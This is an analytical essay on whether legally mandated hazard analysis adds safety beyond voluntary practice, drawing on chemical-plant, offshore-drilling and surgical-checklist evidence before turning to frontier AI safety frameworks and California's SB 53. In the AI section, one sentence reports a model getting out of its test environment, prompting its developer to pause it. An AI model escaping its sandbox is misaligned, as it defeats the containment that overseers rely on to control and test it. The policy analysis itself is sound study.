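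But the sample had only 150 accidents, 55 of them at member facilities. Relative to members' average of 0.81 accidents per 100 facilities a year, the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about half to a rise of about three-quarters. Distinguishing a 20 percent fall from no change would take roughly ten times as much data. The study is good evidence that certification did not eliminate nearly all serious accidents, though few people would have expected it to, and weak evidence that it had no effect.

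The timing also makes an effect harder to find. The researchers treated every member as certified from 2005, although some companies had until the end of 2007. Companies had known since 2002 that auditors were coming, so any improvements they made in preparation before 2005 would count in the "before" period. In one version of the analysis, certification appears to have reduced accidents in 2009, when members had none, but they had also had none in 2004.

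Some companies may have left the programme to avoid the audits. Li and colleagues had no membership records for 2002–2004, and they dropped a firm from the later data if it had been a member in 2001 but not in 2005. The comparison therefore excludes any firm that left for this reason.

The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), uses a smaller sample of 1,136 facilities and again finds no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. The appendix estimates for injuries and hospital admissions point towards improvement but are also too imprecise to rely on.

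One result in the appendix is more favourable to certification. When Li and colleagues applied Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's model to 2005–2010, they found fewer accidents at member facilities, significant at the 10 percent level. They had found no such advantage in 1995–2004. If the audits worked, we would expect an advantage to appear when they began. But this result depends on the same doubtful instrument, and the direct comparison before and after 2005 doesn't support it.

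### Did certification matter more for pollution?

Li and colleagues take their result to suggest that outside checks add little where a programme already works. They argue that preventing accidents is in a company's own interest, so members were already following the safety requirements and auditors had little left to correct. They contrast this with pollution, where Vidovic and colleagues had found in a 2013 draft that certification reduced members' emissions.

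Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that better management attention is a cheap way to prevent accidents, and that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution often takes new equipment and may save the company nothing. In theory, then, an outside auditor should matter more for pollution than for accidents. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which enforcement matters most where a change doesn't pay for itself.

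However, the published article that grew out of the draft, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), does not repeat the pollution result. It follows 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Even the draft had found that members' emissions did not begin to fall any faster after 2005. The poor result for accidents therefore no longer contrasts with a good one for pollution.

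Without that contrast, the argument needs other evidence that the programme was already improving safety when certification began. Li and colleagues found none in their analysis of 1995–2004. A less flattering explanation is that auditors confirmed that a management system existed without learning whether its hazard analyses were sound. This would resemble the result in California, where citing employers only for lacking a written programme had no visible effect on injuries. Another possibility is that certification improved safety, but by too little to detect in 150 accidents.

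It also matters that an association imposed the duty, because a company that disliked the audits could resign its membership, whereas it can't opt out of a federal rule. The association could not fine its members as a government can, and the companies paid their own auditors.

Responsible Care membership may also have reduced government scrutiny. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that participants had fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-participants, and possibly more lenient ones. Comparisons of members with non-members may therefore reflect both the benefit of the programme and the harm from less scrutiny.

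The PSM standard applied to members and non-members alike, so the certification studies test the effect of private checking added to compulsory hazard analysis. They are relevant to a proposal to add auditors, but they can't show what would happen if OSHA stopped requiring the analyses.

### Offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico

In the Gulf of Mexico, the government turned a voluntary hazard analysis programme into a legal duty. In 1991 the Minerals Management Service, the offshore regulator at the time, began to consider requiring oil companies to run safety and environmental management programmes. The American Petroleum Institute published its own version, Recommended Practice 75, in 1993. Much like the onshore PSM standard, it called for hazard analysis, written operating procedures, control of changes, equipment maintenance, training and audits.

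The agency decided to encourage this practice without requiring it. Its surveys of operators in the mid-1990s suggested that adoption was going well, especially among large companies. But the companies were reporting on their own practices, and a firm with a written programme might not have been following it on every platform. The surveys therefore give a rough idea of *v*, the share of firms doing the work, but very little information about *q*, how well they did it.

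By 2009 the agency had changed its mind and proposed to make hazard analysis, operating procedures, control of changes and equipment maintenance compulsory. It had linked failures in these four areas to many of the accidents it investigated. BP and other companies objected that the voluntary programmes were working.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, killed 11 workers and began the largest oil spill in the Gulf's history. That October the regulator issued a final rule that made all of Recommended Practice 75 compulsory and gave operators until November 2011 to comply. A 2013 revision gave workers the authority to stop unsafe work and required outside auditors.

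The disaster is an argument against relying on voluntary programmes, but it isn't clear that the rule would have prevented it. BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, already had safety management systems. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran quote a survey of Transocean crew from a few weeks before the blowout, in which 46 percent thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Another 15 percent thought there were not always enough people to work safely. A hazard analysis team can't consider a problem that nobody dares to mention, and requiring the analysis doesn't reduce that fear. The workers' right to stop the job, added three years later, at least addresses the fear of reprisals.

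Incident records since 2010 offer little help in judging the rule, because so much else changed at about the same time.

| Change | How it could affect the record without better hazard analysis |
|---|---|
| Halt to deepwater drilling, May to October 2010 | Fewer wells on which something could go wrong |
| Drilling safety rule, October 2010 | Set requirements for well design, cementing and blowout preventers |
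| Break-up of the Minerals Management Service, 2010–11 | Separated safety enforcement from the sale of drilling rights |
| New industry equipment for capping a runaway well | Limits the size of a spill after a blowout |
| Removal of more than a thousand old platforms in the following decade | Fewer sites that could report an incident |

Any of these could explain a fall in the number of incidents. Dividing by hours worked would correct for the lower activity, but operators reported their hours and injuries voluntarily until the new rule made the reports compulsory. Rates from before 2011 therefore cover only the companies that chose to report, which were probably among the more careful. The regulator also widened the list of reportable incidents in 2006, so counts from before and after that change are not directly comparable.

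The absence of another such disaster in the decade after 2010 is also weak evidence of improvement. If a blowout on that scale happened once every 40 years on average, the chance of a decade without one would be nearly 80 percent even if no company had changed anything.

Here too, it is uncertain how much companies would have done voluntarily. They would have reacted to the Deepwater Horizon spill without any new rule, since BP lost tens of billions of dollars. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, the commission that investigated the spill recommended self-regulation modelled on Responsible Care, at a time when nobody had published evidence that Responsible Care reduced accidents. The industry founded a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, and the Transportation Research Board noted that many contractors already followed similar British rules. The new rule may well have improved the work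 of smaller operators, but the available records are not enough to confirm it.

### Surgical checklists in Ontario

The surgical safety checklist is a better-measured example from medicine. It is much simpler than a hazard analysis, but both depend on whether the team thinks about the questions or only records that it has asked them. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and checks that any antibiotics were given on time.

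*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths and complications fell substantially after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical checklist. Many hospitals and governments then adopted it. In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after.

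| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals, complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario, complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a very small rise. A fall of a fifth would be an excellent result for a paper checklist, so the study doesn't show that it was useless. But the range excludes a fall close to the near-halving in the original eight hospitals.

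Many doctors concluded that the mandate had led staff to tick the boxes without properly doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but such reports are easy to make. The eight original hospitals had volunteered, and each had a local team that introduced the checklist and trained staff. This is the best reason to expect a practice to achieve less when a government requires it than when enthusiasts take it up.

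Another possible explanation is that Ontario's surgeons may have already been voluntarily giving antibiotics on time and confirming patients' identities long before they received a checklist. Half of the original eight hospitals were in poorer countries, where surgical teams often skipped basic steps before the study began. Deaths in Ontario were already less than half as common as in the original group. Even a checklist used properly would then have had less to correct, and voluntary adoption in Ontario might have been just as disappointing.

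The original study may also have overstated the benefit, since it had no comparison hospitals and some of the improvement could have happened anyway. The Ontario comparison has the same weakness. Some hospitals there had also started using the checklist before public reporting began, so the figures measure the effect of adoption in general, and of compulsion only indirectly. The hospital records Urbach and colleagues used don't show whether a checklist was neglected or unnecessary, which observers in the operating rooms could have determined.

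### Companies that promised to police themselves

A mandate reaches firms that would not have volunteered, and they may respond differently from those that did. EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, provides some evidence on this. A company that finds a violation of environmental law through its own audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can have its penalty reduced or waived. In return, it commits to regular audits. Between 1997 and 2003, nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations this way, ranging from missing reports and labels to a failure to install pollution controls.

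Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether these facilities kept their promise by counting abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured or overfilled tank. Such releases are closer to accidents than the routine emissions in most studies of pollution. An audit might prevent one by finding a crack in the wall around a storage tank.

On average, facilities that made the commitment later had fewer abnormal releases. When Toffel and Short separated them by past compliance with the law, they found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records and none among those with a history of problems. Regulators seem to have noticed the difference, because they later inspected the clean facilities less often but did not significantly relax their scrutiny of the others.

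Volunteers are self-selected even within each category. A company that discloses a violation risks attracting more attention, and one EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that a disclosure would make him more suspicious, so firms with many violations to hide may not have volunteered. A manager who had just decided to take compliance seriously might also have both disclosed a violation and fixed the tanks, in which case the promise to audit was a sign of the improvement rather than its cause. The lack of evidence that facilities with poor records improved does not prove that none of them did.

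Still, this pattern makes it hard to predict a mandate's effect from the experience of volunteers. The facilities that gained from auditing themselves were those that already complied well, and a legal duty would mostly add facilities that don't. If those newcomers did as little with their audits as the volunteers with poor records, *m* in the formula would be close to zero, and the mandate would be worthwhile only if it improved the work of firms that were already careful. A regulator could try to raise *m* by inspecting firms with poor records more closely, and the drop in inspections at well-run facilities would free up inspectors to do this.

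## What investigations and tests show about the analyses themselves

Accident investigators can judge the quality of a hazard analysis in ways that accident statistics can't. After an explosion, they can read the plant's analysis, see whether the team foresaw the accident and find out what managers did with the recommendations. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not write or enforce safety rules, has often done this. Its investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is especially useful because the PSM standard covered the unit involved and the refinery had analysed that unit's hazards three times.

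### The explosion at Texas City

CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that on 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline, after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level indicator showed about 8 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound.

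The tower overflowed into a pipe at the top, and the pressure opened three relief valves for six minutes. The valves discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases, which had a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, liquid shot out of the stack, and the vapour formed a cloud that an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed another 15, all contractors in and around temporary trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

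### What the refinery's analyses missed

The refinery completed its first process hazard analysis (PHA) of the unit in 1993 and revalidated it in 1998 and 2003, using HAZOP each time. According to CSB, none of the three teams recognised that overfilling the tower could send liquid through the relief valves and out of the stack. None checked whether the drum was big enough to hold a release of liquid, and none recommended further safeguards for it.

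The 1993 team considered overfilling but listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard. In a separate review of the relief system, engineers relied on the same instruments to conclude that overfilling was not a credible scenario. Yet nobody added the instruments to the refinery's list of critical equipment, which would have given them priority for testing, or told the technicians how much depended on them. CSB found no record of any work on the level transmitter in the five years before the explosion.

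The PSM standard requires a PHA to address earlier incidents with catastrophic potential. The 1998 team left out two 1994 incidents involving the drum, and the 2003 team left out another from 1999. In all, the stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents before the explosion, and the tower's level had run high during most startups. The teams could have identified the hazard from the unit's own history.

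Industry guidance was also poor on this point. The American Petroleum Institute's guide to relief systems listed 16 causes of excess pressure but left out overfilled vessels, so a team could have followed it carefully and still missed the problem. But after an explosion at Milford Haven, Wales, British regulators had already recommended automatic shut-offs to prevent overfilling.

### What happened to the recommendations

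The 1993 analysis usefully recommended checking whether the unit's relief valves were the right size. A contractor then examined the pipes leading into the blowdown drum, except for the one from the tower that later overflowed. In March 1994 an engineer wrongly concluded that the contractor had examined them all, and the refinery closed the recommendation.

The 2003 analysis asked for a review of the relief valves again. The deadline was 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

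The missing study had already affected a decision in 2002, when a team working on air pollution considered connecting the drum to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. The team dropped the idea because the study of the relief valves was out of date. It then learned that the unit had no such study and that budget cuts had postponed the work.

A completed study might not have prevented the explosion, because the engineers could have assumed again that the level instruments would prevent overfilling. A flare system with a large enough drum would have given much better protection, even if everyone had kept underestimating the chance of an overflow.

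The refinery's procedures required a hazard analysis before anyone placed a trailer near a process unit. In September 2004 a team did a "what-if" analysis for the first trailer and correctly noted that it would stand within 350 feet of two units. The team therefore had to assess the explosion risk, but none of its members had been trained to do so. They attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Contractors moved in that November while two recommendations were still open. Early in 2005 the refinery added nine more trailers without any analysis.

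Audits of recommendations could easily have made the refinery look better than it was. In 2001 BP's auditors found that 9 percent of the PHA recommendations made since the mandate began were still open, including some from 1993. The 91 percent counted as closed presumably included the recommendation about relief valves, since the refinery had signed it off in 1994.

### What the mandate added at Texas City

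Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, had identified the danger of this type of drum long before the law required a PHA. In 1977 it adopted an internal standard that banned new drums venting to the air and called for the gradual removal of old ones. A 1992 Amoco specification called for blowdown stacks to stand well away from other equipment, but this one stood inside the unit. CSB concluded that the refinery should have reviewed the 1992 specification when it revalidated its PHAs, which would have led it to consider removing the drum.

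The refinery also had several opportunities to follow the 1977 standard. In 1997 it replaced the drum with a similar one. In 2002 engineers asked whether a new flare line should be large enough to serve the unit too, and the refinery manager chose a smaller line that saved $150,000. OSHA had cited the refinery in 1992 over another unit's relief valves, which did not discharge to a safe place, and had suggested a flare as one remedy. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in a settlement and did not return to check the company's analysis.

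Coglianese and Lazer describe this situation, in which a regulator has to enforce the changes as well as the study. Amoco had found the remedy voluntarily, but the federal mandate did not get it installed. The mandate may have improved safety elsewhere in the refinery, which had 29 oil refining units, but CSB did not try to estimate how many accidents the hazard analyses there had prevented.

CSB mostly blamed how BP ran the refinery. Executives cut budgets while equipment was in disrepair, the board did not properly oversee the control of major hazards, and staff signed off on requirements that nobody had met. Managers were also reassured by a recorded injury rate only a third of the industry average. That rate mostly reflects ordinary accidents such as falls, so it was a poor measure of explosion risk.

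CSB also criticised the regulators. OSHA had made one planned process safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998, and EPA had never made a planned audit there under the RMP rule. Over 20 years, OSHA had collected $77,860 in penalties from the site. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million. Inspectors look harder after 15 deaths, but many of these violations must have existed before the explosion.

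### Four ways a hazard analysis can fail

Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, drew on CSB investigations besides Texas City to describe how companies misapply these methods. By then, chemical companies had used hazard analysis voluntarily for more than 30 years, and American law had required it for much of that time, but teams still missed hazards or underestimated them.

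The accidents below illustrate four kinds of failure. Except for Texas City, the details come from CSB's list of investigations relevant to reforming the PSM standard.

| Failure | Accident | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The team missed the hazard | BP, Texas City, Texas, 2005 | Three HAZOPs did not foresee liquid escaping from the stack |
| The company trusted a weak safeguard or prediction | Tesoro, Anacortes, Washington, 2010 | The company used industry curves to predict when hot hydrogen would damage steel. CSB found the curves unreliable. A heat exchanger burst and killed seven workers |
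| Managers did not act on a recommendation | Motiva, Delaware City, Delaware, 2001 | Inspectors asked for full internal inspections of acid tanks in three annual reports in a row. A tank exploded and killed a worker |
| The law did not cover the substance | West Fertilizer, West, Texas, 2013 | The PSM list omitted fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 12 volunteer firefighters and members of the public |

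The recommendations at Motiva came from tank inspections rather than a PHA, but the problem of follow-through is the same. An accident can involve several of these failures. Texas City involved the first three, and the Motiva tank was also of a type that CSB says can be exempt from the PSM standard because it operates at atmospheric pressure.

Mandating hazard analyses directly addresses only the last failure, by bringing more plants under the law. Better training or review might help with the first two. Fixing the third requires someone with authority to check the equipment and not just the list of closed recommendations.

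Practitioners still report many of the same problems. *PHAs Common Misses Significant Risks*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers in 2025, lists ten common faults, including three that occurred at Texas City: ignoring where relief valves discharge, documenting earlier incidents poorly and failing to follow up on recommendations.

It is harder to say how common these faults are. Process Improvement Institute's *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* claims that more than 80 percent of PHAs fall short of OSHA's current interpretations of the rule, and that most examine less than 10 percent of the hazards in operations such as startup. If the second figure is roughly right, the weakness at Texas City was very common. But the institute is a consultancy that teaches people to do better PHAs, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, and its summary of the claim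 gives no data.

Counting failures in accident reports wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose a group of plants has 100 hazards, each of which would eventually cause an accident. Their analyses find 90, and the plants fix them all. Investigators would find a faulty analysis behind each of the ten accidents that still happened, even though hazard analysis had prevented 90 others. CSB's work is therefore good evidence of how analyses fail, but not of how often they succeed.

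### Reactive chemicals outside the rules

CSB has come closest to a systematic count in its study of reactive chemicals, which can release heat or gas violently if they decompose or mix with something else. After investigating an accident at Morton International, CSB reviewed incidents across the country. Its *Status Change Summary* reports that it identified 167 serious incidents between 1980 and 2001, of which 48 killed a total of 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that neither the PSM standard nor the RMP rule covered.

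The 1995 explosion at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, which killed five workers, helps explain the gap. EHS Today's *Process Safety* (2001) describes how water leaked into a mixture of chemicals and set off a runaway reaction. The chemicals were not on OSHA's list, and each rated only one or two on a widely used reactivity scale that goes up to four. The danger came from combining them under particular conditions. ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation says U.S. Chemical Safety Board* reports that, for this reason, the CSB considered lists of chemicals an inadequate basis for regulation.

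The finding that more than half of the incidents involved processes the rules didn't cover doesn't show that the rules work. Many of the incidents happened before 1992, when there was no PSM standard. The proportion also depends on how many plants use unlisted reactive chemicals, which the incident count doesn't measure. If 80 percent of reactive processes were not covered and had 55 percent of the incidents, they would have had fewer incidents per process than the covered ones.

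The study is more useful as evidence about the voluntary baseline. According to slides in OSHA's *CSB Study & Report* (2004), it also found that in over 90 percent of the incidents, the information needed for prevention was already documented and publicly available. Oil & Gas Journal's *2-year staff investigation points to gaps in OSHA and industry standards* reports that some companies were making too little use of this information.

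Other companies were evaluating reactive chemical hazards without being legally required to. A process safety specialist at Dow told EHS Today that the company had long included reactive chemicals in its process hazard analyses. A union safety director said of such evaluations that "some companies are already doing this, and a lot are not". This suggests that a wider mandate would change more at firms that currently do little than at companies like Dow.

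The gap in the rules was still there years later. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, summarises a CSB investigation at Optima, where neither rule covered the drying process that failed and the company had no process safety management programme. CSB thought the gap had contributed to the accident. Optima is at least a clear example of a firm that did not adopt such a programme voluntarily, but a legal duty to analyse hazards would have helped only if the resulting analysis had been better than those at Texas City.

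### Would another team find the same hazards?

Reading old analyses after an accident is a poor way to measure how reliable the method is, because investigators know what the team should have found. A fairer test would be to have two teams analyse the same plant separately, then compare the hazards they list. Another would be to give a team a design with known hazards and count how many it finds.

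Comparing two lists can even give an estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 60 hazards and the second finds 50, with 40 on both lists. The second team has found two-thirds of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all the hazards, there must be 75 in total:

60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The first team would then have found 80 percent of the hazards and the second 67 percent. Together they would have found 70 of the 75 hazards.

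The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful, because engineers with similar training may overlook the same hazards and some hazards are obvious to everyone. Two teams with identical lists would appear to have found everything, even if both had missed the same serious hazards.

The three HAZOPs at Texas City reached the same wrong result on the most important hazard. They were not independent, because the 1998 and 2003 studies revalidated the original. OSHA allowed plants to update an old hazard analysis instead of starting again, which saves a great deal of work but makes it easier to carry an early mistake forward. A new team that analysed a few sections of the plant without seeing the old study would find some of these mistakes at modest cost.

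Researchers disagree about how useful hazard analysis methods are in practice. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) cites work by Rae and colleagues that questions the value of some methods, partly because it is unclear how professionals use them. Martelaro and colleagues also interviewed eight people who work on or teach about complex systems. They heard that formal hazard analysis was mainly done in regulated industries, and that some organisations avoided looking for hazards because a record of them could make the organisation culpable.

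Eight interviews are too few to establish how common either pattern is, and most of the people the researchers approached did not take part.

### What OSHA's inspectors found

OSHA inspects plants that have not had accidents as well as those that have, so its findings could be more representative than those of CSB's investigations. However, EHS Today reported in 2001 that unplanned process safety inspections, usually after an incident or complaint, outnumbered planned ones three to one. Inspectors cited the PHA section of the PSM standard more often than any other section except the one on operating procedures. One OSHA official told inspectors to expect "a whole lot of paper, but not a whole lot of implementation".

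These inspections took an average of 279 hours, compared with 22 for an ordinary safety inspection. The most thorough kind, which checks a plant's whole process safety programme through interviews and field observations, was rarer still. CSB found that federal inspectors made only nine planned inspections of this kind between 1995 and March 2005 in the industries OSHA had targeted, none of them at a refinery. State agencies made another 48, including six at refineries.

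After Texas City, CSB urged OSHA to inspect refineries more thoroughly, and in 2007 OSHA began a national programme to do so. Inspectors again cited refineries over their PHAs. By then, ten years had passed since the deadline for refineries' initial studies, so inexperience with the rule was no longer a good excuse. A refinery can have a PHA on file and still break the rule if the study omits an earlier incident or nobody has resolved its recommendations.

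Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, however. An inspector can more easily prove that a document is missing than that a team of engineers overlooked something. A refinery with tidy records and shallow analyses could receive fewer citations than one with good analyses and a backlog of paperwork. An increase in citations may also mean only that OSHA sent more qualified inspectors.

CSB thought OSHA needed to do more planned inspections. It compared OSHA's programme with Britain's, where specialists spent 80 to 150 days a year on planned inspections of each refinery. That is enough time to examine whether an analysis is sound and whether the safeguards work. But CSB compared only the amount of inspection, so it did not show that British refineries had fewer accidents as a result.

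### Why accidents continued after the rules

By the early 2000s, American and European regulators had based their rules on the idea that most chemical accidents result from poor management. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks*, pointed out that the accident record did not fit regulators' expectations. American accident reports for 1995–1999 showed no significant trend, and European reports of major accidents had remained roughly constant. They suggested that either management systems mattered less than people believed, or the rules had failed to give firms systems that worked.

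Rosenthal and colleagues favoured the second explanation and suspected that many firms, perhaps most, did not have effective systems. The later American filings showed a modest fall in accidents, which leaves less to explain, but the fall was still smaller than the regulators had predicted.

One way to test the first explanation is to see whether well-managed plants have fewer major accidents. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched the accident histories of 1,086 plants with the everyday injuries and illnesses they reported to OSHA. If good management prevents accidents of every kind, plants with few everyday injuries should also have few chemical accidents. The study found only weak evidence of this.

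That result is weak evidence against process safety management, because a plant that is good at preventing falls can still be bad at preventing explosions, as Texas City was. The study is a better argument against using injury rates to choose which refineries to inspect, a practice for which the CSB also criticised OSHA.

Supporters of management systems often cite European accident reports. A committee of European regulators, quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues, found that management failures had contributed to more than 85 percent of the accidents in these reports. But we can't conclude much from this figure without knowing how many accident-free plants have the same failures. Suppose investigators find serious management problems at 85 of 100 plants that had accidents. If they would also find them at 85 of 100 similar plants without accidents, the problems do not help predict which plants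 will have an accident. If they would find them at only 40, the odds of an accident are 8.5 times as high at plants with such problems.

Rosenthal and colleagues proposed studies that compare plants in this way. The comparison requires a definition of an effective system that researchers can apply before they know which plants had accidents. Otherwise, any accident can be taken as proof that the plant's system was ineffective, and no evidence could show the second explanation to be wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues thought that neither the European rules nor EPA's provided such a definition.

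Nevertheless, more evidence supports the second explanation. Texas City had the required analyses but did not maintain the safeguards or finish the relief valve study, and OSHA's inspectors often found the same gap between documents and practice elsewhere. California's injury prevention rule, which seemed to help only where inspectors looked beyond the written programme, also fits this explanation. Most of the evidence comes from plants that were already in trouble, so it is stronger evidence that some firms had poor systems than that most did.

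A third possibility, which Rosenthal and colleagues did not include, is that hazard analysis works well but the rules added little because many firms were already doing it.

Lubrizol, a chemical company, seems to have been partly in this position. Its process safety manager told EHS Today that the PSM standard had helped the company formalise many things it already did. Lubrizol had broadened its PHAs to comply, and the manager said a legal duty made it easier to justify resources. Managers have reasons to praise a rule in a trade magazine, and neither change proves that the company had fewer accidents. But they suggest that a mandate can slightly improve existing work even at a firm that does it willingly.

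The three explanations can hold at different firms. Lubrizol may have gained a little from the mandate, while the Texas City refinery produced the required studies but left the drum in place. The mandate's average effect depends on how many firms resemble each of these, and accident investigations can't establish that number.

This uncertainty is now part of the dispute over EPA's 2026 proposal to weaken the RMP rule. EPA says the duties it added in 2024 have not been proven effective. CSB (2026) replied that removing them before the whole industry has implemented them would prevent anyone from measuring their effect. CSB is right that a lack of results this early is not evidence that the duties have failed.

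## What the evidence implies for AI developers

Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in roughly the same position as American chemical companies in 1992. The leading developers were already studying how their products could cause a disaster when legislators made part of that work compulsory. It is easier to find out what AI developers did voluntarily than what chemical companies did, because many AI developers publish their procedures. But the laws are too new for accident records to show whether they prevent accidents that the voluntary work would not.

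### What developers did voluntarily

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does when it finds them. The first came out in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more did so later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not kept their promise.

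Most frameworks start with a threat model, which describes a plausible way for an AI model's abilities to lead to a catastrophe, such as a novice using it to make a biological weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that threat becomes a serious concern. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test would make it look safer than it is. The developer promises that if the model crosses the threshold, it will add safeguards before release, such as blocking dangerous answers and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft.

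A framework resembles a chemical company's procedure for doing hazard analyses. The analysis of a particular model appears in a separate document, usually called a system card or risk report, which many developers publish with each major release.

METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each common element.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use the model | 12 |
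| Some internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out the model's full ability | 7 |

A framework can include all nine elements and still be poor, since METR checked only whether each was present. The frameworks also cover different hazards. Google DeepMind's addresses five, including misalignment, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Meta's addresses cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's concentrates on more ordinary problems, such as insecure code and discrimination. A survey of which companies have frameworks would not show these differences.

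### How good the frameworks are

Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
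| xAI | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its grades are averages of expert opinion. One of the 37 indicators is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and endorsing it is more a political position than a safety practice. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about the other four. I trust the broad gap between the top and bottom of the table more than the order within each group, but neither is evidence about accidents.

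It is harder to know how faithfully developers follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to the decision to release a model. It also noted that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's internal safety advisory group. Outsiders can find these weaknesses by reading the written rules, but usually only insiders can tell whether staff ran the promised tests properly or released a model despite a bad result.

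*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes four levels of outside assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. Most outside assessments use public information and products. When developers do give assessors private information, the developers can substantially influence the assessment's timing and scope, and what the assessors publish. So there is reasonable evidence about how many leading developers analyze hazards, but very little about how well.

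### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or withdrew pledges to pause unilaterally, and some developers made pausing conditional on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

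This is a clear case of a company changing a voluntary commitment for commercial reasons, so the previous year's practice is a poor guide to what developers would do without a law. The effect on safety is less clear. A pledge matters only if the company would have kept it, and Anthropic had never had to choose between keeping this one and losing a large amount of market share. Its framework still received the highest grade in July, partly because the company had committed to third-party audits. Developers may also pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did with an unreleased model after the model got out of its test environment.

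Anthropic's change also tests the idea that a mandate stops firms from backing out. California's AI law, already in force that February, requires developers to have a framework and follow it, but they can change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law may keep Anthropic from abandoning its framework altogether, but it did not keep this pledge in place.

### What the laws require

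The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in the bill that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. It argued that a mandate was still necessary because not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

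Each of these developers must describe how it approaches ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and risks from using its own models internally, but the law leaves the content to the developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill set no particular standards for the plans, and the final text still requires only a description of the developer's approach. A developer could therefore comply fully even with a very high threshold for concern.

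The larger change is that a developer can now break the law by not following its own framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company covered, that is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue per violation.

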